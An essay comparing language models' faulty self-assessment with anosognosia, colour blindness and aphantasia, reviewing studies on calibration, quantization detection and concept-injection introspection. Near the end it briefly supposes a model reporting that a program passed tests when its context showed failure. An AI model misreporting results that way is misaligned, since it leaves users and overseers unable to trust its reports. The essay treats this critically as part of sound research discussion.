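A patient's earlier accurate belief gives treatment a target. Most of the patients Antoniello and Gottesman re-examined acknowledged their paralysis within a week, and they already knew what an arm is and what it means to move one.

A language model's closest equivalent to an earlier accurate state is its state after pretraining and before post-training. Researchers call a model calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that nearly all the pretrained models it tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with a billion parameters or fewer, and that post-training can destroy this calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*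 (2026) lists several earlier studies that found a similar decline.

One reason may be how developers score answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Training against such scores rewards confident guesses.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measures a model's calibration before and after training. The model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on mathematics problems, rewarded only for correct answers, and tested on a mathematics competition. Its accuracy and confidence both rose during training, but confidence rose too much, and one measure of calibration error increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

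As with the patient, the model's self-assessment was accurate at first and later became inaccurate. But the patient's prediction stayed the same while the ability disappeared, whereas here the ability improved and confidence rose faster. This is closer to the invented model that became more confident in training. Reminding the model of what has changed would be the wrong remedy, because the error comes from its increased confidence and not from outdated information.

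Calibration before post-training also differs from accurate self-assessment. A model can assign well-calibrated probabilities to possible answers without being able to state how good it is at arithmetic. A pretrained model has not yet learned to answer as an assistant describing its own abilities, so it may have no settled self-assessment. Its calibration can also fail. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that pretrained models became underconfident about mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

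Undoing post-training would therefore recover better-calibrated probabilities, but it would also remove the behavior that makes the model an assistant, and it might not produce any accurate statements about what the model can do. Gentler corrections exist, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that the existing methods that improved calibration during this kind of training also reduced accuracy.

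When models' stated self-assessments improve, the evidence suggests that the models have learned something new. The ten models that Yax and colleagues trained started with nearly worthless estimates. Kim and Moon trained three models on records of their own accuracy. On kinds of task left out of the training, the average overestimate fell from 13–16 points to about 2 points or less. When they trained the same models on another model's record, the predictions moved towards that model's level of accuracy. Two of the three began to underestimate themselves because they had learned from a weaker model. If the training had been reviving an accurate belief that a model already held about itself, another model's results should not have shifted its predictions so much.

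There is therefore no support for inferring that an ordinary model has an accurate self-assessment to restore, and a developer who wants one should expect to build it. The inference could still hold for a model that has lost an ability. Quantized models may be the best place to look, since the full-precision original remains available for comparison. To check for the pattern seen in anosognosia patients, a tester would ask the original and the quantized copy to predict their success on the same tasks, then run the tasks on both. If the original predicted its results accurately, and the copy made the same predictions but failed more often, the copy would have a self-model that was accurate before quantization but is now out of date.

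## The injury: monitoring that was lost and monitoring that never developed

Most people paralysed on one side by a stroke know that they are paralysed. Paralysis alone therefore can't explain anosognosia, so neurologists have looked for further damage that only unaware patients have. One possibility is that this damage breaks a monitor, a process that tracks a person's performance and corrects the self-model when performance changes. Another is that nobody has a monitor that reports paralysis automatically, so all patients have to work out that they are paralysed, and unaware patients fail to do so. The disagreement matters for the comparison with language models because they never had such a monitor to lose.

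### Where the damage lies

Neurologists first compared the lesions of unaware patients to find a shared region, and they found several. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, lists the parietal lobe, the neighbouring temporoparietal cortex, the insula and the thalamus, usually on the right side. A stroke can also cut the fibres between two regions and leave both intact, so later studies have estimated which connections each lesion interrupts.

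In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (2019), Pacella, Foulon and colleagues studied 174 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. They identified three systems whose damage or disconnection contributes to unawareness of hemiplegia: the premotor loop, which helps prepare movements; the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and memory; and the ventral attentional network, which redirects attention to unexpected events. They concluded that people need all three working together to be aware of their own movements.

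This differs greatly from the older idea that the fault lies in the motor system of the right hemisphere. *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues, 2020) contrasts that idea with newer theories, which place the fault in the systems that update beliefs or process information about the self and the body.

Lesion network mapping uses scans of healthy people to find which other brain regions are normally active in step with the site of a patient's lesion. Lesions in quite different places may belong to one network. *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia* (Kletenik et al., 2023) applied the method to 267 lesion locations from people who had lost vision or strength, only some of whom knew about the loss, using scans from 1,000 healthy people.

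They found one network for unawareness of blindness, another for unawareness of weakness, and a third that the two conditions shared. The shared network centred on the hippocampus and the precuneus, which the medical outlet ReachMD associates with memory. Isaiah Kletenik's explanation, reported by Haley Bridger of Brigham and Women's Hospital, is that people recognise a visual deficit by comparing what they see now with what they remember, and then update what they know about their abilities. This explanation goes beyond what the maps show. Network mapping shows which connections a lesion probably disturbed, but not what those connections were for, and it uses healthy people's connections in place of the patient's own.

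Patients' behaviour also suggests that unawareness has separate parts. A 2018 paper by Gabriella Bottini and colleagues, which Izawa and colleagues cite, describes double dissociations between unawareness of motor, visual and sensory deficits. For example, some patients are unaware of their paralysis but know that they have lost vision, and the reverse is true of others. If the difference ran in only one direction, one deficit might simply be easier to miss. A single monitor that a stroke either breaks or spares can't easily explain a difference in both directions, which supports Gainotti's suggestion of separate monitoring.

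Some neurologists doubt that the damage affects self-awareness specifically. After right-hemisphere strokes, unawareness of spatial neglect seems to be more common than unawareness of hemiplegia. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* argues from this that the right hemisphere may do much of its work with little consciousness, so damage there tends to go unnoticed whatever function it affects.

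### A broken monitor or an undiscovered loss

Supporters of the broken-monitor view think the brain normally detects mismatches between intended and actual performance. If a stroke disables the detector, the arm can fail to move without the brain registering the failure, and the patient still believes that the arm works.

In 1990 the neurologist David Levine questioned whether any alarm normally signals a loss of function. On his discovery account, people find out about the loss by observation and inference, rather than feeling it at once. For example, everyone has a small blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves it, but hardly anyone notices it until somebody shows them how to test for it.

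A paralysed arm is much easier to discover than a blind spot because it fails at everything the patient tries to do with it. Patients may still take a long time to discover the paralysis if the stroke has also removed sensation from the arm, drawn attention away from that side of the body, or weakened the memory and reasoning needed to make sense of repeated failures. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* reviews several theories, including missing sensory feedback, psychological denial, and the possibility that patients feel the paralysed limb moving.

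The lesion studies do not settle which account is right. Damage to the premotor loop is consistent with a broken detector, because the loop helps plan the movement. Damage to attention and memory fits Levine's account equally well, because a person who cannot notice or remember failures will struggle to learn from them. Both kinds of damage may contribute in the same patient.

The double dissociations don't require separate monitors either. Different losses leave different evidence, and patients may meet one kind before the other. People discover a weak leg when they try to stand, and they often learn about a failing memory from their relatives. A patient who had stayed in bed since the stroke might have learned about the memory problem but not the weak leg.

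Levine's account fits language models better because it does not require them to have had a working monitor. It requires only a mistaken belief, a lack of ability that produces no signal of its own, and a failure to gather or use the evidence. When a model multiplies two eight-digit numbers incorrectly, it generates the wrong digits by the same procedure it would use to generate the right ones. The error may not be apparent until someone checks the product with a calculator.

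Levine's patients have the evidence in front of them, but the stroke has made it harder for them to use it. A model, by contrast, may reason well but never see the evidence, because the conversation ends before anyone runs the program it wrote. Even so, giving models a chance to discover their abilities may not be enough to correct their self-assessments. Variengien gave recent models free access to the web and to programming tools so that they could test their own capabilities, and the models barely changed their self-assessments. Most of the changes came from models finding out where their training data ended and assuming that they must have been released after that date, which is a reasonable inference but isn't based on their performance.

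### What quantized models report about the damage

The case for an injury is strongest when someone has damaged a model that worked better before. Izawa and colleagues did this by quantization, which reduces the precision of a model's weights, so they knew exactly what they had changed. They applied three methods to Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, whose names give their size in billions of weights. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, replaces each weight with the closest permitted value. The other two, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to choose values that should disturb the model's output less.

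In the questions about anomalies and quantization, the researchers told the model there was an even chance that its weights had been changed. They compared each damaged copy's answers with the original's, because the originals could not reliably report their own condition either. They switched off the models' written reasoning throughout. Neither the 8-bit nor the 4-bit copies reliably reported the change.

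Not all of these results can be read as anosognosia, because many of the copies had almost no disability to notice. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8-bit versions of the two Qwen models and the Llama model all scored within half a point of the originals. A report from such a copy that nothing is wrong would be false about its weights but roughly accurate about its abilities. Other copies were much worse, which makes them better candidates for the comparison with patients. Simple rounding to 4 bits lowered Qwen3-32B's score of 69 by 43 points, and AWQ lowered Gemma's score by 19 points at 8 bits and 26 at 4 bits.

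Even for them, the questions differed from those doctors ask. A doctor asks whether the patient can raise the arm. Asking a model for its bit-width is closer to asking which artery is blocked, which even patients who are fully aware of their paralysis could not answer by introspection. A model might not know how many bits its weights use and still predict correctly that it will now fail more arithmetic problems. The experiment therefore shows that models do not report the injury, but it leaves open whether they know about the disability.

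Izawa and colleagues next looked for traces of the damage that a model could in principle have used. Their text classifier barely beat guessing overall. It recognised 48% of Gemma's 4-bit answers but only 30% of its 8-bit ones. Reading the answers would therefore have given the models very little evidence of the damage.

The activations of the quantized models were far more informative. The researchers gave the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify the version from the activations at each layer, or stage of processing. Its accuracy was at chance before the first quantized layer, rose to nearly 100% immediately after it, and stayed above 80% through the last layer. The pattern of the activations was enough to identify the version without their overall size, but size alone was not enough, with accuracy peaking at about 60%.

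Since the signal existed, the next experiments tested whether training could connect it to the model's answers. This mostly failed when the models judged from text. Models trained to judge a single answer improved from 33% to about 38%. When they saw answers from all three versions side by side, they picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, though they still confused the other two. They could recognise severe damage only when they had better answers to compare it with, much as Kletenik thinks that patients need a memory of how they used to see.

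Training on internal signals worked much better at first. Izawa and colleagues attached the same adapter, a small set of additional trained weights, to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions and trained it to produce the correct bit-width. All three versions received identical prompts, so the answers could differ only if the adapter used differences in the models' internal processing. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100% on all 80 phrasings of the question, including 20 that were not used in training.

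The adapter had learned to match labels to particular patterns rather than to recognise damage. It had been trained on GPTQ, and it failed on models quantized by the other two methods, labelling their 8-bit versions as 16-bit. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers kept GPTQ but changed the group size, the number of weights that share a scaling factor. An adapter trained on both GPTQ and AWQ did not work on other schemes either. When asked more general questions, the trained models became more likely to report an anomaly or quantization whether or not they had been quantized.

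The adapter's failure fits Izawa and colleagues' view that patients lose monitoring circuits which language models probably never developed. If the models already had a general monitor that was disconnected from their answers, training might have reconnected it and helped with other kinds of quantization too. However, a short course of training may favour the easiest solution even when a better one is available. The experiment also leaves open whether larger models, or models that reason before they answer, would do better.

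### Whether models have any monitoring to lose

Even if models lack a monitor for quantization, they may be able to detect other changes in their own processing. The main evidence comes from concept injection, which the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey introduced in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To inject the concept of capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read text in capitals and subtracted its activations for a comparison text, which left a pattern representing capitals. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected "thought".

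Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. The successful answers also came too early for the model to have worked out the concept from its own strange output.

Lindsey set four conditions for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and the state's influence must not pass through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just be more likely to produce a particular word. The experiments gave only indirect evidence for the last condition. Most attempts failed, and Lindsey called the ability highly unreliable.

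Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to the monitoring that patients may have lost. The researchers inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked about it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have checked the word against a record of what it had been about to write, and the injection falsified that record. If so, the model has a small piece of monitoring that researchers can disrupt, as the comparison with an injury requires. But this monitoring tracks where a word came from, not how well the model performs a task.

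Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large models that anyone can download and also found detection. They used 821 concepts, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力*. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, and neither reported an injection when there was none. But the models often detected an injection and could not identify the concept, so they guessed words such as "apple".

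In a follow-up that 商傳媒 also describes, Lindsey and colleagues found that the original model gains the ability to detect anomalies while developers train it to be a chatbot. If models can gain this ability in post-training, they could presumably lose it in later training. That would be a loss of monitoring, unlike the missing quantization detector.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what such models detect. In Lindsey's trials, the model was in an unusual state only when someone had injected a concept, so it could answer correctly by detecting that something was odd. They therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

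Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections in the original test, often reported these prompts as injections too. Even when the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and no intervention, they failed to tell the two manipulations apart. Llama's answers were near chance and leaned towards injection, while Qwen's leaned strongly towards no intervention. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed the harder test. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test does not establish introspection, though they don't claim to have shown that the models lack it.

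Their objection is strong against the claim that models inspect their own thoughts. It matters less for the comparison with anosognosia, because a patient might need only a crude alarm, even one that other things can also set off. If a patient's brain merely registered that something was wrong whenever they tried to use the left arm, they would have a reason to investigate.

The crude alarm in models, however, does not seem to respond to the right things. It can react to an injected concept, but the quantized models gave no consistent sign of detecting their lower precision, even when asked only whether anything had been modified. One reason may be that an injection changes activations suddenly, at particular places in the text, whereas quantization affects all of them from the first word, leaving no normal activations in the same conversation for comparison. Izawa and colleagues suggest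 that future researchers could train a model to learn what its activations look like without quantization and report departures from that pattern. But the experiments used different models, so the contrast between injection and quantization needs a direct test.

Shiller repeated the concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that do not involve introspection. The review, published in December 2026, also examined models' tendency to deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs. Shiller's doubts apply most directly to open models. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that companies do not let outsiders inspect, so Shiller puts the burden on researchers at those companies to show that their models are different.

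A more direct test of the injury comparison would remove one ability from a model and leave the others intact. Researchers can attempt this by unlearning (training the model to lose particular knowledge or skills) or ablation (disabling selected parts of it). They would ask the model to predict its success at the affected task and at several unaffected ones, before and after the change. If its performance fell on the affected task but its predictions stayed the same, its self-assessment would have missed that specific loss. Training the model to refuse the task would spoil the test, because it might then say it cannot do the task only because it has learned to refuse.

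The models that Yax and colleagues trained lost the ability to answer the questions but still predicted the original models' success, as they had been trained to do. Although they may resemble such a case, they show little about what a model would do after losing an ability without such training.

### Repair, recovery and hidden signals

In patients with anosognosia, the evidence points to several systems and the connections between them. In a model that never learned to monitor its abilities, there may be no broken part. The adapter in the quantization experiment improved the model's answers by adding something that worked only in the conditions the adapter was trained for. Engineers should therefore not assume, by analogy with brain injury, that they can restore accurate self-assessment by finding and repairing one faulty component.

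Local obstacles may still interfere with particular reports. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. A developer could remove such an obstacle, but the model would then report only what it could already detect.

The comparison also fails for spontaneous recovery. In Levine's account, patients may recover awareness partly by accumulating experience of failure, but a model with fixed weights cannot do this by itself. A tester who finds a false self-assessment has no reason to expect a better one next month unless somebody changes the model or the information it receives.

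The inference that holds up best is that a system may contain a signal that never reaches its report. This inference no longer depends on evidence from patients, because researchers have found such signals in models. The quantization study is one example, and *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) is another. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether one had taken place. The model could succeed only by using information it had stored from the first part.

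At first the model seemed to have no such information, because the probability that it would answer "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then used the logit lens, a technique that estimates what a model would answer if its processing stopped at an earlier layer. Near layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, but it fell steeply in the last two or three layers, so the signal didn't show in the final answer.

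Changing the prompt could get the model to report what it detected. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only to 0.8%. A vaguer question, about whether any concept seemed especially salient, worked better still. Combined with irrelevant filler text, it raised accuracy to 84%, where 50% is chance. The same explanatory document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy fell from 75% to 38%, so there is no reliable way to get a model to report what it detects.

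It is also unclear how much of the effect is introspection. Injections changed the answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. In several conditions, these answers changed more than the answers about injections did. But random noise of the same strength hardly changed the answers about injections, and the model's internal activity often identified which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread".

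Finding a signal inside a model does not mean that the model knows the truth. The classifier in the quantization study learned from labels that the researchers supplied and the model did not have. Singh and colleagues note more generally that a state can vary with something without being about it. For a similar reason, Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. The trained adapter would probably fail that test, because an outsider with access to the activations could identify the bit-width with a simple classifier. The internal signals can still be useful to a tester, even if the model never learns to report them.

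Clinicians test each deficit separately, and models should be tested the same way, whether or not they have separate monitors. Lindsey found that the ability to disown an inserted word depended most on an earlier layer than two other introspective abilities did, which suggests different mechanisms. The quantization adapter failed on a new rounding method, and the models that Yax and colleagues trained to predict their accuracy in arithmetic did not learn to predict it in medicine. A correct report about one internal change, or an accurate estimate in one subject, is therefore weak evidence that the model will be right about another. A company that wants to know whether its model can judge its own legal analysis has to test it on legal analysis, even if the model has just judged its own programming correctly.

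## A closer human comparison: people who never had the ability

Some people lack a common ability from birth and grow up without knowing it. Their self-model was never accurate about that ability, whereas in anosognosia an injury makes the self-model out of date. Their case looks like a better match than anosognosia for a language model that never had an ability, or never had an accurate view of it.

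### Colour and smell

The chemist John Dalton was about 26 when he realised that he was colour-blind. He had taken up botany, which made him pay attention to colours, but when he asked whether a flower was blue or pink, people thought he was joking. Franklin (2016), in *John Dalton's eyes*, quotes Dalton's 1794 report to a Manchester society, in which he said he had always thought several colours were "injudiciously named". In the autumn of 1792, he happened to see a pink geranium by candlelight. It looked sky-blue to him by day, but now it looked red. Only his brother saw the same change.

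The engineer William Pole took longer to doubt his eyesight. Pole (1859) recalls in *On Colour-Blindness* that he was about eight or ten when he mistook a piece of red cloth for a green leaf. His friends came to suspect his eyesight, but he insisted that he saw colours clearly and only confused their names. The people who corrected him often disagreed with each other about the names, which strengthened his opinion. He began to doubt his eyes only when he was nearly thirty, after he made a glaring mistake and defended it against everyone else's evidence.

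Many people with deficient colour vision still don't know they have it. Woldeamanuel and Geta (2018), in *Prevalence of color vision deficiency among school children in Wolkite, Southern Ethiopia*, tested 844 children with an average age of nearly 12. They found 35 with deficient colour vision, of whom 32 had not known. Adults may be somewhat more likely to know. In *Congenital Colour Vision Deficiency among Patients Attending Outpatient Department of Ophthalmology*, eight of 14 affected patients, with an average age of 27, did not know, though the sample is very small.

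*A Global Perspective of Color Vision Deficiency* (Almustanyir, 2025) reports that countries with established school screening, such as Britain and Japan, often detect color vision deficiency in early childhood. Elsewhere it often goes undetected until adolescence or adulthood. Japanese children presumably have no more insight into their own vision than Ethiopian children do, but they find out earlier because their schools test them.

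People born without a sense of smell usually discover this as teenagers, according to *Hidden consequences of olfactory dysfunction* (Keller and Malaspina, 2013), which collected reports from 1,000 people with smell disorders. As children, many had copied other people's reactions to smells. One had assumed the sense developed with age, and another had thought that smelling, like religion, required enough faith. Diagnosis takes longer. *Human olfactory dysfunction* (Schäfer, Schriever and Croy, 2021) reports that patients or their parents notice the first signs at around age 10, on average, and that the final diagnosis comes 13 years later.

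Schäfer and colleagues also describe a study of 9,139 people who said that their sense of smell was normal. Tests showed that 3.4% of them, or about 310 people, had practically none. Nearly all of these people must have lost it during their lives, since only one or two people in 10,000 are born without it. The study therefore reveals little about the congenital condition, but it shows how easily people overlook a missing sense of smell, which fits Levine's discovery account. For example, one of Keller and Malaspina's respondents lost it at 72 and noticed only when a daughter complained about the smell of a dead rodent in the house.

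### Faces and mental images

Developmental prosopagnosia is a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces. Schools do not usually test for it, and researchers use the standard questionnaire to screen adults, so many people probably learn only in adulthood that their difficulty has a name. Shah, Gaule and colleagues (2015) introduced this questionnaire in *The 20-item prosopagnosia index (PI20)*. The questionnaire can work only if people with the condition know they are well below average, as Tsantani, Vestner and Cook (2021) note in *The Twenty Item Prosopagnosia Index (PI20) provides meaningful evidence*.

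Researchers disagree about how well people know their own face recognition ability. Ventura, Livingston and Shah (2018) titled their paper *Adults have moderate-to-good insight into their face recognition ability*. Matsuyoshi and Watanabe (2020), whose work included a survey of 855 people, replied with *People have modest, not good, insight into their face recognition ability*. The disagreement may be small. *Forgetting faces over a week* reports that several studies have found medium-sized associations between the 20-item questionnaire and tests of face recognition. By the usual convention, that means a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5, so the questionnaire would account for roughly a tenth to a quarter of the variation in test scores.

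In *Associations between self-reported and objective face recognition abilities* (2021), Estudillo and Wong found that the association between self-ratings and test scores came entirely from people with low or high ability, with none among people in the typical range. Poor recognisers thus seem to have more insight than the colour-blind schoolchildren, perhaps because friends tell them when they fail to recognise them. Studies that recruit people who already suspect they have prosopagnosia will overstate this insight because they miss those who don't suspect it.

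Nobody else can see whether a person has mental images, so a lack of them is easier to miss. For *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table and describe how bright and distinct the image was. Most of the scientists he first approached protested that they had no such images. They had taken phrases like "the mind's eye" for figures of speech and thought Galton fanciful for believing otherwise. Galton compared them to a colour-blind man who has not discovered his defect.

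People still find out in much the same way, when somebody tells them the phrases are meant literally. Researchers named the condition aphantasia in 2015, and the publicity brought them emails from more than 14,000 people, most of whom said they had never had mental images. *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* puts the prevalence of the extreme form at 0.7%.

Galton's scientists were right that they lacked mental images but wrong to think other people lacked them too. *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* (Dawes, Keogh and colleagues, 2020) also cites evidence that people with aphantasia lack images rather than having them without being aware of it. But *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes a person with aphantasia who lacked insight into their own performance on a memory task thought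 to require imagery. They did as well as other people, except when the task demanded great precision. A single case can't show how common this lack of insight is.

### How a missing ability stays hidden

People who never had an ability learn the words for it from others who do, and they can often use those words correctly by relying on other cues. Red looked to Pole like a dark yellow, and he eventually worked out that he had been identifying many red objects by that shade. If his testimony had ended there, he wrote, nobody would have had reason to think him blind to red. Galton found that men without mental images could still give lifelike descriptions of what they had seen.

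The cues usually work, so mistakes are rare enough to explain away. Pole blamed the names of colours, and the children who could not smell blamed their age or their lack of faith. These guesses were reasonable, because people can usually do what everyone around them does. Some of the children knew they were pretending, so they were aware of the failure and wrong only about its cause.

A good test of colour vision removes cues other than hue. Woldeamanuel and Geta used Ishihara plates, where the number and its background are both made of dots that vary in size and lightness, so only hue reveals the number. Dalton came across a similar test by accident when candlelight changed the colour he saw in a flower that had itself stayed the same.

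People who have never had an ability can fail to notice that they lack it if they learned the vocabulary for it from people who have it, can use that vocabulary by relying on other cues, and are not tested. Unlike the usual account of anosognosia, this explanation doesn't require damaged self-monitoring or an earlier period of accurate self-assessment. A language model also learns its vocabulary from people with abilities it may lack, such as seeing, smelling and remembering last week.

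### Pfau's claim about human abilities

The AI researcher Jacob Pfau drew this comparison in a short online post, *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies*. No other published work seems to compare language models to people with developmental unawareness.

Pfau argues that pretraining gives a model overwhelming evidence that authors have standard human abilities, including good vision, reliable tool use, and memory that lasts from one occasion to the next. The model therefore acts by default as if it had these abilities too. If it insists on a badly wrong description of a picture, it may be writing as a sighted author would. Pfau thinks this should be the default explanation for any surprising failure of ability.

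Pfau mentions colour blindness and aphantasia as human parallels and notes that people discover them through targeted tests. On this view, models need tests and training aimed at particular abilities and will improve one area at a time. Pfau judged that Gemini 3 had mostly overcome the problem in vision but not in memory across conversations.

The post reports no experiment, but its argument can be tested. If a model takes its view of itself from human authors, it should overestimate itself at tasks people do better and underestimate itself at tasks it does better. Pfau does not discuss the underestimation, but it is the better test because a general tendency towards overconfidence would not produce it.

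GPT-5's denials of knowledge fit this prediction well. It understated its knowledge most on share prices, and hardly anyone can recall a company's closing share price from years ago. The results with images fit only in part. Most of the weaker models overestimated their accuracy, as Pfau would expect, but the strongest ones underestimated it, which doesn't fit because human authors see well. Variengien's suggestion that models rely on descriptions of earlier AI systems would explain that underestimate better, and it could explain the share price results too. Models may also draw on both what humans can typically do and how earlier AI systems were described.

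Pfau could reply that developers had already overcorrected the strongest models' estimates of their own eyesight. That might be true, but the claim becomes impossible to refute if every overestimate counts as the human default and every exception counts as a correction. The programming results are also hard to explain this way. Human programmers' code often fails at first, so a model that predicts almost certain success before starting has not simply adopted a human success rate. Rewards in post-training may explain this better, although published text may also make success look more common than it is, because it shows mostly code that worked.

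Training experiments partly support Pfau's expectation that improvement will be piecemeal. What Yax and colleagues' models learned about their accuracy did not carry over to distant subjects, but the effects of Kim and Moon's training extended to new kinds of visual task, so a correction can spread within an area.

A more direct test would use tasks that people are known to do well and earlier AI systems badly, or the reverse. People can easily count the chairs in a photograph, which earlier models did badly, but few can translate between fifty languages, which earlier models did fairly well. A tester could ask a model to predict its success at many such tasks and see whether its wrong predictions more often match the reputation of people or of earlier models.

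Pfau also suggests that some apparent misalignment comes from a model's false belief that it can do something. This is plausible when an assistant promises to remember a user's preference next month but no software stores it. Such a belief would be a poor excuse if a model reported that a program had passed its tests when the results in its context showed that the program had failed.

### Keeping the correction

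People who discover such a lack can investigate it using their own experience. After seeing the geranium, Dalton looked at sunlight through a prism and saw only two or three colours where other people saw six. Pole thought that a colour-blind investigator was better placed than a normal-sighted one, because almost everyone he met could describe normal vision to him. A model's training text contains plenty of such testimony, but in ordinary use the model seldom gets results of its own to compare with it.

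People also remember what they find out. For the remaining 52 years of his life, Dalton knew that his vision was unusual and stayed interested in it, though he explained it wrongly. He believed that the fluid in his eyes was tinted blue and asked his doctor to check after his death, but the doctor found it clear.

Inherited colour blindness lasts for life, so a person needs only one good test to learn about it. A model with fixed weights keeps a correction beyond one conversation only if software stores it or developers retrain the model. A stored correction can also go out of date, because a company can replace the model behind an assistant at any time. A note that the old model could not count the people in a photograph might then lead the new model to underestimate its own ability.

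A person can remember a test and still not accept its result. Galton describes a man who could not tell red from green once an examiner had adjusted their intensities, but still considered his colour sense quite good for all practical purposes. The human cases are also simpler in one respect, because a colour-blind person is like other people in most other ways and has one assumption to correct. A model differs from human authors in so many ways that no short list of tests will cover them.

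Even so, the developmental cases call for a different remedy. Mrs. M.'s doctors could hope that she would recover the understanding of her body that she'd had for most of her life. Pole had never understood his colour vision, so he needed a first measurement. Most models are in Pole's position for most abilities that a tester can check, because they have no earlier accurate self-assessment to recover, but a test can supply one. The main exceptions are models that have lost an ability, such as badly quantized ones.

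The test should exclude other cues, as an Ishihara plate does. A model can correctly answer that a dog in a picture has four legs without using the picture, so a tester should include a dog drawn with five legs. The developer then has to add the result to the model's standing instructions or training so that it affects the model's answers, and test again whenever the model changes.

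## The felt body and the signals it sends

A colour-blind person may need somebody else's test to discover the deficit, but a healthy person who lifts an arm can feel it rise without looking, because muscles, joints and skin send signals about its position. Many neurologists explain anosognosia for hemiplegia as a fault in how the brain uses these signals. A text model has no body to send them, so any conclusion about the model that depends on this explanation needs a substitute for bodily sensation.

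### How the brain checks a movement

Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, describe an account that neurologists have taken from research on motor control. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy of it. It uses the copy to predict the sensory signals that the arm will produce if it moves as intended. A process called the comparator then checks the prediction against the signals that return from the body. If they match, the person has the sense of having reached for the cup. If they differ enough, the comparator produces an error signal, and the person realises that the movement went wrong.

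On this account, the sense of having moved comes mostly from the prediction. Healthy people correct small errors in their movements without noticing the error or the correction, and sensory feedback has little effect on their awareness until its mismatch with the prediction passes a threshold. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou therefore see anosognosia as an exaggerated form of this normal unawareness. The threshold may depend on experience, since *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* (2014) reports that people became worse at detecting their own errors after training with unreliable visual feedback.

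Unawareness could arise at several points in this sequence. The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients never form the intention to move. Without an intention, the brain doesn't predict movement, so when the arm stays still, even a healthy comparator has no error to detect.

Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert argued instead that patients do intend to move and do predict the result. In their view, evidence that the arm hasn't moved fails to register, perhaps because the stroke has damaged the areas that receive it or because the patient neglects that side. Anna Berti's group agrees that the intention is intact but thinks the stroke has damaged the comparator itself. In *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, Berti and Pia (2005) linked denial of paralysis to lesions in areas that programme movements, especially the premotor cortex. They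 mainly compared 17 patients who were unaware of their paralysis with 12 who knew about it; both groups had spatial neglect. The result suggests that the brain may monitor a movement with the same network that produces it.

Heilman's proposal does not easily explain patients who say that the arm has just moved. If they never intended the movement, it is hard to see where the false impression comes from. The other two proposals readily explain it as the patient mistaking the predicted movement for a real one.

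### Do patients intend to move?

Early attempts to detect the intention to move recorded muscle activity and produced conflicting results. Chest muscles normally contract on both sides when a person uses either arm. In 1994 Heilman and colleagues asked an anosognosic patient to squeeze a grip meter with the weak hand, and neither side contracted, which suggested that the patient had no intention to squeeze. Berti and colleagues questioned the diagnosis because the patient could apparently squeeze the meter a little. When they asked a patient of their own to reach with a paralysed left arm, a muscle at the back of the neck tensed on the left side, as it did in a healthy person. Each result came from a single patient, so the recordings could not settle whether anosognosic patients intend to move.

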